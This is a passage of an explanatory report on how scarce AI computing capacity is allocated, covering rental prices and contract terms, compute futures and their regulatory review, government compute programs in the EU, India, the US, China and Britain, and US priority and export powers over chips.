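SemiAnalysis said November's fall was the first month-on-month decline for many contracts. Elon Musk replied that SpaceX was seeing prices fall for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little, but rise significantly for large blocks with fast networks. SpaceX rents out large blocks, so it gains if customers believe this. But Musk also publicly asked for GB300s that were already online, to run xAI's Grok model and free SpaceX's own chips for training. This suggests that ready capacity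 is still hard to find.

SpaceX also had its own reasons to cut prices. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s. It also reported that SpaceX expected to install newer chips next year and wanted to fill its short-term leases quickly. Cheaper small clusters should help start-ups and enterprises more than frontier labs. A one-month fall in prices is weak evidence that the shortage is ending, especially since memory makers have already sold most of their 2027 output.

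Price data may soon improve. On December 1, S&P Global Energy began publishing daily American rental prices for four Nvidia chips, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible service. The gap between the two will indicate how much extra customers pay to be sure of keeping their chips.

### Why the hourly price isn't enough

A start-up can afford the computing hours it needs and still be unable to rent them. In late 2025, CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, raised prices by more than 20% and started asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one. By October 2026, cloud providers often wanted as much as 30% upfront, Hindustan Times reports. Sometimes they also required a guarantor who would pay if the start-up couldn't.

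In 2025 a start-up backed by Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. At $5 an hour, the run would cost

120 × 1,460 hours × $5 = $876,000.

A three-year contract for the same chips would cost $15.8 million. If the supplier wanted 30% upfront, the start-up would have to pay $4.7 million before it began, more than five times the cost of the run. It could try to rent out the chips for the other 34 months, but at $4 an hour it would lose another $3 million.

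Suppliers set these terms partly because many neoclouds borrow against future rent, and a lender can rely more on three years of committed payments than on two months. A young company that rents from them may also go bankrupt before its contract ends. But the terms favor customers with cash and good credit, even when someone else would pay more per hour. This adds to the problem that limited budgets already cause when bids decide who gets capacity.

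Very large customers can get more flexible terms. Sen reports that Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX capacity through 2029 but can leave at short notice.

Long minimum terms can also leave chips with the wrong users. Some companies hoard chips, while others overestimate demand and have to resell. Instinct, a start-up with a popular AI assistant, raised $1 billion in September. Even so, its chief executive, Noah Shinn, has struggled to decide whether to buy enough compute now for 100 million future users, because the company could fail if those users never come.

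### Brokers and investors

Brokers look for capacity that larger buyers have missed. San Francisco Compute, or SF Compute, inspects data centers and rents out their chips to customers ranging from Nvidia to small start-ups. One promising site in rural America turned out to house its servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop. Inspections help small customers, who can't easily check a distant provider's security and equipment themselves. A broker can also lease chips for a long term and rent them out for shorter periods, but it must charge enough to cover the weeks when nobody wants them.

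Some investors take on that risk for the companies they back. Y Combinator opened a cluster for its start-ups in July 2026. A three-year lease on 120 chips has room for 18 consecutive two-month training runs, so an investor with many start-ups can use a contract that would ruin any one of them. Other venture capital firms offer to guarantee their start-ups' payments. Radical Ventures has a team that tracks available GPUs and sometimes tells suppliers about a start-up before the firm decides to invest, so that chips are ready.

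These arrangements are in effect a private tier, because access depends on who backs the start-up. They make better use of long leases, but they don't help a hospital or small manufacturer that needs computing power for the same two-month job.

### Hedging the rent for 100 chips

Futures contracts, which are traded on an exchange and lock in a price today for a later date, could protect buyers from price changes. On August 11, 2026, CME Group (2026), a large American exchange company, announced two futures contracts based on rental prices for Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell B200 chips. It planned to launch them on October 5 if regulators approved.

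Each contract represents a month's rent for one chip, or 730 chip-hours, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). The final price depends on an index of hourly rents from Silicon Data, a data company backed by the trading firm DRW. The contracts settle in cash, so the losing side pays the difference in price and nobody delivers chips.

Suppose a firm needs 100 H100s for one month next spring and futures for that month cost $5 an hour. It buys 100 contracts, which cover 73,000 chip-hours, and budgets $365,000. When the month comes, it rents chips in the usual way. If the index averages more than $5, the firm receives the difference for every hour, and if the index averages less, it pays the difference. Its net cost is

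73,000 × (5 + R − I),

where R is the hourly rent it actually pays and I is the index. The table shows four possible outcomes, ignoring trading fees.

| Outcome | Index | Firm's rent | Rent bill | Gain or loss on futures | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents rise | $6 | $6 | $438,000 | +$73,000 | $365,000 |
| Rents fall | $4 | $4 | $292,000 | −$73,000 | $365,000 |
| Firm's rent rises more than the index | $6 | $6.80 | $496,400 | +$73,000 | $423,400 |
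| Firm can't find chips | $6 | None | $0 | +$73,000 | None, but the work isn't done |

If R and I are equal, the cost is fixed. The risk that they differ is called basis risk, and it could be large for compute. Silicon Data's own research found that the performance of rented Nvidia GPUs can vary by up to 38%, according to Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy*.

In the last row, the firm makes $73,000 but has no chips. If it must have them, it needs a reservation, which also fixes the price, as long as the supplier delivers. Futures are more useful to a firm that is confident of finding chips and worries only about their price.

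A hedge also requires ready cash, because exchanges take a deposit and collect losses as they arise. If the futures price fell by $1 in January, the firm would have to pay $73,000 then, although it wouldn't benefit from cheaper rent until spring.

A neocloud can do the reverse and sell futures, a position that gains value when rents fall. This would make its income more predictable and might lower its borrowing costs. It might then offer shorter contracts to small customers, though it would still lose money if its chips sat idle. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended improving the financial market for compute to help start-ups and academics get large-scale capacity. Cash-settled futures could do that only indirectly, by encouraging suppliers to build more or relax their terms.

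### Why compute futures can't be priced like wheat

When a good can be stored, its price today limits its futures price. Suppose wheat costs $200 a tonne, and storage and interest for six months cost $10. If the six-month futures price were $230, a trader could buy wheat now, sell a futures contract, store the wheat and make a sure profit of $20. Traders would keep doing this until the gap closed, so

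F ≤ S + c,

where F is the futures price, S is today's price and c is the cost of storage and interest.

The rule fails for compute because nobody can buy an hour on a chip in December and deliver it in June. If an H100 rents for $5 now, June futures could cost $8 or $3. The price depends on what traders expect:

F = expected rent in June + risk premium.

*Arbitrage and rents in European long-term transmission rights* (2026) explains how the premium works for electricity, which is also hard to store. If more sellers than buyers want protection, the futures price falls below the expected price, and speculators earn the difference for taking the risk. Buyers who fear price spikes may instead push the futures price above the expected price. Indebted neoclouds could therefore make compute futures cheaper, while start-ups worried about the shortage could make them more expensive. The expected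 rent is also hard to estimate, since a better chip could reduce demand for the H100 by June.

Advance reservations still somewhat limit how far futures prices can rise above the price of reserving capacity. A trader who could reserve June capacity at $6 an hour while June futures were at $8 could sell futures, rent out the reserved chips in June and keep about $2 an hour. But the trader needs a supplier with chips to reserve, so the limit is weakest when capacity is short.

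Most enterprises buy tokens, so chip futures match their costs poorly. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) proposes futures on tokens instead. In its simulation of a surge in demand, these futures reduce the volatility of a firm's compute costs by 62–78%. The result depends on assumptions about how token prices move, and no token futures market existed to test them against.

Chip-hours also differ from one another more than tonnes of wheat do. Kelly Littlepage, who runs a start-up building a compute futures market, told Axios that compute fails every test of a commodity (*The push to create a futures market for AI compute*, 2026). The start-up proposes a combinatorial auction, in which buyers can bid for a whole package. It is working with Paul Milgrom, who won a Nobel Prize and developed a similar system for selling radio spectrum.

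Suppose 1,000 connected chips are available. A lab bids $5 an hour per chip, but only if it gets all of them, while ten small firms each want 60 chips and bid $6 an hour per chip. An auction that sold chips one at a time would give the small firms 600 and leave 400 that the lab can't use. A combinatorial auction would compare the lab's total of $5,000 an hour with the small firms' $3,600 and give the lab the whole block. If the small firms bid $9 per chip instead, they would win with a total of $5,400 an hour.

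### Can traders trust the index?

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures, has to consider whether someone could manipulate the price used to settle a futures contract. In August it asked for public comments within 60 days. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes rental markets as fragmented, with most prices set in private deals and a few dominant companies that may have considerable pricing power. Its preliminary view is that compute may not yet be standardized or traded widely enough for normal futures.

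A cloud company that bought 10,000 CME contracts would gain $730,000 for every 10-cent rise in the index. If the index relied on only a few deals, the company might raise it by renting some chips at a high price and secretly giving the customer a discount on storage. David Wender, a former trader who now works on compute standards, told Transformer he was concerned that suppliers could use this kind of disguised discount to make their chips look more valuable to lenders.

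Price indexes can also miss the largest deals. Compute Desk, a competitor of Silicon Data, bases its index on prices from independent neoclouds, while the biggest AI companies build their own data centers or negotiate in secret. An index could therefore track small customers' rents accurately but miss most of the market.

Futures might also affect who gets chips, and the CFTC has asked whether they would change how suppliers divide capacity among buyers. A supplier that profits when the index rises has a reason to withhold chips from the market the index tracks. Traders at Enron, an American energy company, did something similar around 2000, when they helped create electricity shortages in California to raise prices. Exchanges now require collateral and monitor trading, but Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, told Transformer that the agency has no authority to supervise the technology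 companies.

### Waiting for approval

In August, CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, complained about the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). On September 21, the CFTC told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days to November 9 (金融界, 2026, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*). That ruled out the October 5 launch. By late October, the agency had received more than 100 responses to its request (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

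In November the CFTC decided to extend the review by at least another 60 days, unnamed people told the Financial Times. According to these people, cited in 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, the agency wants more meetings with the companies that compile the indexes. Trading therefore cannot start before early 2027.

CME's competitors are developing contracts on other indexes. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, is working with Ornn, and Architect Financial Technologies and Nodal Exchange have each partnered with Compute Desk. Competition may improve the indexes, but it could also split traders among several small markets, where a single large order would move the price.

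A European exchange has already started. On December 3, Compute Desk (2026) announced futures on a trading venue regulated in Cyprus. They settle in cash, based on rents for reserved H100, H200, B200 and B300 chips. Only professional traders who join the venue can use it, so a small start-up would probably need a member to trade on its behalf. The market is too new for anyone to know whether a firm could buy 100 contracts there without pushing up the price.

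## Capacity owned or paid for by governments

A small customer that can't meet a rental company's terms may be able to get computing time from its government. Some governments own machines and award time on them, as the European Union does. Others pay part of the bill when a user rents from a private company, as India does.

Governments can own accelerators or subsidise users' access to computing from other providers. Ownership secures access to the hardware, but the government must choose it years in advance. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), which examines both methods for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports that some people now consider Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer a mistake because its ordinary processors suit AI research poorly. Subsidies take effect sooner and let users choose their chips, but they don't help in a shortage if every provider is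 full.

An award usually takes five steps. An applicant proves that it is eligible, then describes its project and the chip-hours it needs. Officials or outside experts review the request. If they approve it, the applicant gets a quota to use by a certain date. On a shared machine, its jobs then join a queue, so they may still have to wait.

### Europe's routes for industry and science

The EU's AI Factories are supercomputing centers that also offer training and technical help. The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which the EU and participating countries fund equally, provides free computing time on them. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* describe one call for industry only and another, also open to companies, for science and EU projects. Its *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* and *AI Factories Access Calls* give details of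 the industry routes.

| Route | Size of award | Length | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground (industry) | Small | 1–3 months | Within 2 working days, in order of arrival |
| Fast Lane (industry) | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | Within 4 working days, in order of arrival |
| Large Scale (industry) | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | Up to a year | Competitive evaluation, with two cut-off dates a month |
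| AI for Science | Fixed | A year | About a month of peer review |

An allocation of 50,000 GPU-hours is enough to run 23 accelerators full-time for three months, and would cost $200,000 to rent at $4 an hour. The start-up that needed 120 GPUs for two months would use about 175,000 GPU-hours, so it would have to apply through the Large Scale route.

Playground and Fast Lane save time by not ranking projects by merit, but if requests exceed the available chips, computing time goes to whoever applied first. Industrial users can receive up to 30% of EuroHPC JU's share of computing time. A January presentation by EuroHPC JU (2026) listed ten AI Factories, from Stuttgart to Vilnius, that were still waiting for new systems.

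### India's subsidized accelerators

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹103.7 billion, or about $1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar. Companies bid to supply accelerators, and the lowest bid for each type of chip sets its rate. The average rate was ₹115 per GPU-hour, and the government paid 40% of it, according to a March 2025 reply in the upper house of India's parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025). Users therefore paid ₹69. By March 2026, the average user price was about ₹65, or 70 cents, and providers had offered 38,231 GPUs (IANS, 2026).

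These prices are far below market rates. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner* listed one Nvidia H200 at ₹140 (about $1.55) an hour in March. By late November, H200s were renting for $6.53 an hour in completed deals elsewhere.

Eligibility depends on the type of user. According to IndiaAI, a researcher can qualify with 150 citations or an h-index of 5 (at least five papers with five or more citations each). A start-up needs official recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹5 million of annual revenue or ₹10 million of funding. These tests screen out some weak applications, but they also exclude new researchers and companies whose ideas may be good.

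After officials have checked its documents, an applicant submits a technical plan, the expected impact and a draft bill. IndiaAI automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for 26 days. A committee reviews larger requests, which it accepts from the 1st to the 25th of each month, and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next. Missing the June 25 deadline by a day therefore lengthens the wait for a decision from 15 days to 45. Successful applicants must start within 30 days and pay the provider whatever the subsidy doesn't cover.

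### American credits and Chinese vouchers

The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) mixes the two methods. Davies and Vipra report that it combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million of private contributions. In such partnerships, companies often give cloud credits, hardware or staff time instead of cash. At $4 per chip-hour, the full $110 million would have bought 27.5 million hours of accelerator time, which OpenAI's Abilene site could supply in less than 12 days.

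ACCESS, another American program, awards researchers credits they can use on different machines. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) explains that ACCESS sets exchange rates between machines by testing their performance. If one machine does twice as much work per hour as another, an hour on it should use about twice as many credits. Researchers can then switch machines without applying again.

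Some cities in China offer vouchers that cut the cost of computing by 40–50% for AI start-ups and research, according to *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024). The state also runs regional data centers, and the national plan "Eastern Data, Western Computing" puts new ones in western provinces, where energy is cheaper. Davies and Vipra found that provinces and cities have considerable freedom in carrying out national plans, although Zachariadis and colleagues describe the Chinese system as centralized.

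| Program | Capacity or budget | Price to the user | Who qualifies | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Factories | Time on shared supercomputers | Free | Firms and researchers in eligible countries | 2–4 working days for small and medium requests |
| IndiaAI | 38,231 GPUs offered by March 2026 | About 70 cents per GPU-hour | Depends on citations, revenue or other tests | Automatic below 5,000 GPU-hours, otherwise 15–45 days |
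| NAIRR pilot | $110 million, including private contributions | Free or subsidized | Researchers, on merit | Depends on the review |
| Chinese city vouchers, 2024 | Varies by city | 40–50% off | AI start-ups and research groups | Varies by city |

### Fair shares and credits in Britain

Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed seven British organizations that run or fund research computing. Two of them, JASMIN and DiRAC, divide computing time very differently because they are short of different things.

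JASMIN serves environmental scientists and has about 55,000 processor cores and 60–80 petabytes of storage. It is short of storage, so it can manage its processors with light rules. It uses fair-share scheduling, in which a group that has used a lot recently moves down the queue. A typical scheduler adds up points for several things, including how long a job has waited and how little its group has used. A simple version, with invented weights, is

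priority = hours waited + 100 × (1 − group's share of recent use).

Suppose a climate group has recently used 8,000 core-hours and an ocean group 2,000, so their shares are 80% and 20%. A climate job that has waited 24 hours scores 24 + 20 = 44. An ocean job that arrived an hour ago scores 1 + 80 = 81 and runs first. The climate group still has computing time left, and its job will start as soon as there is room.

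Past use counts for less over time. If its weight halves every week and the climate group runs nothing for two weeks, the group's 8,000 core-hours count as 2,000. If the ocean group's total has meanwhile risen to 6,000, the shares are 25% and 75%, and a new climate job starts 50 points ahead of a new ocean job.

The choice of weights can reverse the order. If the formula used 10 instead of 100, the climate job in the first example would win by 26 to 9. Zachariadis and colleagues therefore treat such settings as policy decisions and recommend that operators publish guidance on them.

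DiRAC serves physicists and astronomers at four sites and is short of computing time, so it controls use more strictly. Reviewers assess about 67 applications per round, judging the science and the technical case separately. Successful projects get credits for processor or GPU time, and unused credits expire every quarter. DiRAC investigates projects that use less than 50% of a small award or less than 80% of a large one.

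For example, a project that is allocated 300,000 GPU-hours for the quarter and uses 210,000 loses the other 90,000. Because it used 70% of its allocation, DiRAC would also investigate if the award counts as large. These rules discourage researchers from asking for too much, but also give them a reason to run unimportant jobs before the quarter ends.

Peer review is also slow. DiRAC and another British service, IRIS, take months to complete an allocation round, and operators told Zachariadis and colleagues that reviews can require 60–100 hours of staff time. That may be worthwhile for a large award, but it makes little sense when a researcher wants to test an idea on one GPU. *FAIR-Compute* recommends a quick route for small requests, similar to Europe's Playground.

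### Why chip-hours are a poor guide to results

One facility director told Zachariadis and colleagues that scientific output is "poorly correlated with the allocation units being used." This is the director's judgment rather than a measured correlation, but it is plausible. One project may make a discovery in 1,000 GPU-hours, while another uses a million to confirm an expected result. Most users can't predict how much science their hours will produce.

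Accounting adds to the problem because facilities usually charge for the cores a job reserves, whether or not it uses them. *FAIR-Compute* proposes dividing the work done by the capacity reserved, so a job that keeps 40 of its 100 cores busy would score 40%. This score would reveal idle cores, but a core can be fully busy with a useless calculation, so *FAIR-Compute* also recommends at least one measure of results.

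*FAIR-Compute* uses a simulation to show that a busier machine can produce less scientific value. The 500 simulated jobs had deadlines and scientific values totaling 2,388 points. A scheduler with full advance information finished all of them on time. Ordinary scheduling rules finished about 340 on time and earned 1,552–1,612 points, roughly two-thirds of the total. Yet the ordinary rules kept the machine 82% busy, compared with 61% under the fully informed scheduler, and the average wait was 560 minutes rather than about 1,055.

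The same gain would be hard to get in practice, because researchers would exaggerate how urgent their jobs were if that got the jobs run sooner. In another test, without deadlines, simple rules did nearly as well as the best schedule the team could find. The average wait was 113 minutes when jobs ran in order of arrival, 83 under a tuned priority rule and 84 under the best schedule, which was designed for a slightly different goal. Operators can therefore improve their current software before replacing it.

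Zachariadis and colleagues couldn't obtain suitable British job records, so they built these tests from American data and created artificial congestion. They also report single runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Allocation rules matter much more when capacity is scarce. When the researchers replayed the real American records, the machine was only 25% busy and the choice of rule hardly mattered.

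Studies of whole programs find high returns. An evaluation of British research supercomputers estimated benefits of 6.5 to 19.5 times the cost, and an evaluation of the Met Office's weather supercomputers estimated 9 times. The two evaluations used different methods, so they don't show which program was better. They also report average returns for each program, and an additional GPU-hour for the same users could be worth far less.

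### How India's capacity was used

By March 2026, the IndiaAI Mission had approved 190 projects. Government bodies had 78 of them, start-ups and small firms 76, and universities and researchers 27. By August the total had reached 237 projects with 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

Support was more concentrated than the number of projects suggests. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that one company, Sarvam, received 4,096 H100s for a project costing ₹2.47 billion, of which the government paid ₹987 million. At ₹140 an hour, ₹2.47 billion would buy about 17.6 million GPU-hours. That is almost twice the total reported for all 237 projects, which therefore probably excludes the companies building large models.

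The subsidies suggest the same. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* showed ₹13.3 billion of subsidies allocated by about May. Even at the full ₹140 each, the 9.3 million GPU-hours would have cost the government only ₹1.3 billion. Most of the money therefore seems to have gone to a small group of model builders. The government had picked 12 from more than 500 proposals in the first two phases, according to the Press Information Bureau.

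Much of the capacity was unused. *Democratising Compute in India*, published by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, reported in February 2026 that the portal had just over 300 users and that only 15,114 of roughly 40,000 GPUs were in use. The institution suspects that slow approvals are to blame. Subsidies make chips affordable, but officials then have to ration them, so users wait for access instead of paying more.

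Some of the idle GPUs may not have been installed. The official count includes chips that providers have promised, and in mid-2025 two of the first ten providers had not yet deployed theirs, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

The service also didn't suit everyone. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) quotes a consultant, Abhijeet Kate, who said a seven-day limit on leases creates risks for companies adapting a model. Kate estimated that training used about 80% of the GPU-hours, while more than 60% of the start-ups asking for access wanted to run finished models. Start-ups that serve customers all year need access for longer than a week. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, said many of the GPUs were poorly suited to training the largest models.

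In October, an official said there was still "not enough uptake" in India and that providers should be able to sell their capacity to anyone in the world, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). This makes sense as long as Indian users can get the chips back when they need them.

The government also plans to buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs and hand it out to applicants. At the earlier average of ₹115 an hour, this would cost about ₹50 billion, nearly half the mission's original budget. Providers would have a guaranteed income because taxpayers would pay for the chips even when they were idle.

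Sarvam, one of the program's recipients, has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Other recipients have released speech, video and multilingual models. The government also counts 20 AI tools now in use at public institutions, but those came from its competitions and may not have used subsidized computing. None of this shows what the companies would have built without help, or how many people use the models.

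More than 40% of the budget of India's AI mission goes to compute. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the money should go to data in Indian languages instead, and expects compute to get cheaper anyway. H100 contract rents rose 60% in the year to October, which is evidence against that expectation, at least in the short term. But the unused GPUs support the view that many Indian teams, like many European manufacturers, need something else before they need compute.

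### Do large firms get most of the benefit?

Davies and Vipra warn that public computing money may mainly benefit large companies, some of which sell the capacity. About 77% of the GPUs in India's first round were Nvidia H100s or H200s, and the providers include parts of the Reliance and Tata groups. Other companies may use public machines to build products and keep all the profit.

Suppliers don't seem to have made excessive profits from the Indian subsidy. Competitive bidding pushed prices far below market rents, and providers asked to sell abroad to stay profitable. A voucher that users can spend at the market price offers less protection against excessive profits, because in a shortage it can raise rents, including for users without vouchers.

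Governments may deliberately concentrate capacity on a few users. Split among the 237 smaller projects, Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs would have come to 17 each, too few for any of them to train a large model quickly. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY told Singh that India should focus on a few strong players for this reason. Subbarao would instead start by giving language and safety researchers a basic amount with little paperwork, and give start-ups more as they show results. Subbarao also warned that allocating capacity first come, first served favors institutions that already have staff to write proposals.

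The public can also get a financial return on these subsidies. In June the Indian government was set to take 1–2% of Sarvam in exchange for subsidized computing, in a funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $15–30 million, more than the ₹987 million (about $11 million) subsidy. The government could therefore gain, unless later awards were much larger or Sarvam's value falls.

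Davies and Vipra suggest that governments could require users to publish their findings or share their models, but still let them sell products. EuroHPC JU asks users to acknowledge the support and submit a report. India lets the model builders keep their intellectual property, and the Takshashila Institution notes that the country's portal doesn't require anyone to share models or data. Stricter conditions would spread the benefits more widely, but they could drive away companies that can afford to rent elsewhere, which are also the companies that need public help least.

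Governments can also buy equipment that works with several suppliers' products, or reserve some capacity for testing chips from smaller firms. Davies and Vipra don't expect this to be enough, because a few companies dominate the global chip industry. They also recommend competition rules, such as requiring dominant firms to give others fair access to essential software like Nvidia's CUDA, which programs need in order to run on Nvidia's chips.

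A subsidy is wasted if the recipient would have bought the same computing anyway. Officials could test this by comparing projects that narrowly won an award with those that narrowly missed one. If both groups produced similar results a year later, the awards probably made little difference. This comparison would require records of rejected applications too. *FAIR-Compute* recommends that British facilities start recording, anonymously, why they turn requests down.

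## Legal powers to put some buyers first

A government can change who gets computing capacity without owning or paying for any of it. It can order a supplier to serve one customer before another, block a sale, or attach conditions to it.

### How a rated order works

The main American law for putting some orders first is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president require companies to put contracts that promote national defense ahead of other work. The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The government can therefore use the Act to make a company sell to it, but not to seize the company's data centers.

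The Commerce Department applies Title I to industrial goods through rated orders, under rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. DO-rated orders go ahead of all unrated orders, and DX-rated orders go ahead of both. The supplier normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It generally has to accept, even if that delays customers who ordered earlier, and it can't charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order.

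Suppose a company will finish 1,000 AI servers by March 31. A lab has ordered 700 and a hospital group 300. A military contractor then places a DO order for 200, due the same day. If the company can build 200 more in time, it can fill all three orders. Otherwise the contractor gets its 200 and the other two share the remaining 800, even if their servers are already packed for shipping. If a DX order for 900 then arrives with the same due date, that buyer gets 900, the contractor gets 100, and the lab and the hospital group get nothing.

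The Act protects a supplier from damages if it breaks a contract because it has to obey a rated order, so the hospitals probably couldn't recover their losses from the server maker. The priority rules also don't require the server maker to serve the hospitals before the lab, because both orders are unrated.

The server maker must put the same rating on its own orders for parts, and its suppliers must do the same. The rating therefore reaches Nvidia, but American law can't compel TSMC's factories in Taiwan to honor it. A rated order can more easily change who gets Nvidia's available accelerators than how many TSMC makes.

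The buyer must meet the supplier's usual terms and can't use a rating to get more than it needs, or to get it sooner than it needs. A supplier may also refuse an order for something it provides only for its own use and hasn't sold for two years. A company that has never rented out its accelerators could probably use this exception, but Azure could not. If a company has sold some of what it makes, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of output it sold, whichever is greater. SpaceX leases more than 300 megawatts to Anthropic, so it would probably have to accept rated orders for at least that much capacity.

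### Reserving capacity by order

If rated orders aren't enough, or would badly disrupt the economy, Commerce can issue an allocation order. eCFR's *Allocation Actions* lists three types:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet.
- A directive tells a company to do something or stop doing it, such as moving a facility from one purpose to another.
- An allotment limits how much of something may go to a specific defense use.

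If a set-aside order left 5% of a 100-megawatt data center idle, the owner would lose about $245,000 of rent a day, based on the earlier estimate of what a megawatt earns. The order could limit that loss by letting interruptible jobs use the reserved capacity until it is needed.

Allocation orders must spread the burden fairly among suppliers and can't ration goods at the retail level. Before the government controls how a material is distributed across the civilian market, it must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without causing appreciable hardship. The statute, as quoted in the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), requires this finding only for control of general distribution, although the Congressional Research Service overview *The DPA Modernization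 Act of 2026* (2026) describes it as a condition for using Title I at all. Under the statute's wording, a rated order for 200 servers doesn't need the finding, but a national plan to divide accelerators among labs, enterprises and factories probably would.

### Has the Act been used for AI?

There is no public sign that the government has used Title I to take AI chips or cloud capacity from commercial customers. CRS's account of recent uses covers vaccines, munitions, minerals and energy. Routine defense orders are a partial exception, because a priority rating on military electronics extends to the chips inside them. The regulations cite semiconductors for a navigation system as an example.

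The most direct proposal came from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. Its *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended a DX rating for items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem," as part of a national project to build AI at least as capable as people in every kind of thinking.

Such a broad rating would do little to settle competition among the labs, because all DX orders rank equally. If two conflict, the supplier fills the one with the earlier delivery date, or the one it received first if the dates are the same. The labs' orders would go ahead of those from enterprises and carmakers, and also ahead of DO-rated military orders, so an order for an AI cluster could delay one for a radar set.

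The government has also used or threatened to use the Act on AI companies for other purposes. President Biden invoked it in 2023 to make companies share safety test results, in an order that President Trump later repealed. In February 2026, defense officials threatened to use it to get unrestricted military use of Claude, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). That dispute was about the terms on which Anthropic supplied its model, not the company's computing capacity.

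Energy projects may get priority sooner than AI does. The Act also allows priority orders for scarce equipment essential to expanding domestic energy supplies, and the Interior Department adopted rules for using this power in December 2026. A power plant could then get transformers ahead of a data center that ordered them earlier. The president has also invoked the Act's funding powers for grid equipment, partly because of AI's electricity demand, as Mondaq's *President Trump Invokes DPA Title III For Fossil Fuel And Grid Expansion* explains.

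In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have stretched "national defense" until the Act became a general tool for intervening in the economy. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would partly address this by limiting the Title I priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

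As of December 5, 2026, the Act expires in less than a week unless Congress renews it. A stopgap funding measure moved its expiry from September 30 to December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the measure became law in early September. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, but they can arguably still place rated orders under some existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

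### Export rules as a way to divide chips

When supply is fixed, blocking a sale to one country leaves more chips for buyers elsewhere. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have applied this idea to almost the whole world by sorting countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Few limits |
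| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | A national cap equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with exceptions |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year didn't count toward the cap, and approved companies could install more. But an approved American cloud company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and could put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country.

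The 38,231 GPUs offered under India's public program would have used about three quarters of the national cap if they had all counted as H100s. The cap covered very different users, so an Indian hospital group with a large order could have competed with an AI start-up for the same allowance. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

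The GAIN AI Act would have required companies to give American buyers a chance to buy advanced chips before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. Nvidia opposed the measure, saying the company never deprived American customers to serve others, and Congress left it out of the final law in December.

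A month later, Commerce put a similar preference into its licensing rules. Officials had previously presumed that they should refuse sales to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, but the January 2026 rule let them consider these sales case by case. The exporter has to show that American supply is sufficient, that the sale won't delay American orders, and that production for China won't take factory capacity from chips for American users. For each product, the total computing power shipped to China also can't exceed 50% of what American customers receive, so if they got 1 million H200s, China could get up to 500,000.

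The supply conditions could be stricter than the cap, because during a shortage an exporter would struggle to show that no American buyer was waiting. How strict they are in practice depends largely on whether officials check this themselves or accept the exporter's word.

Commerce has since tightened its controls again. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes an interim rule from November as the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

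### Chips in return for safety oversight

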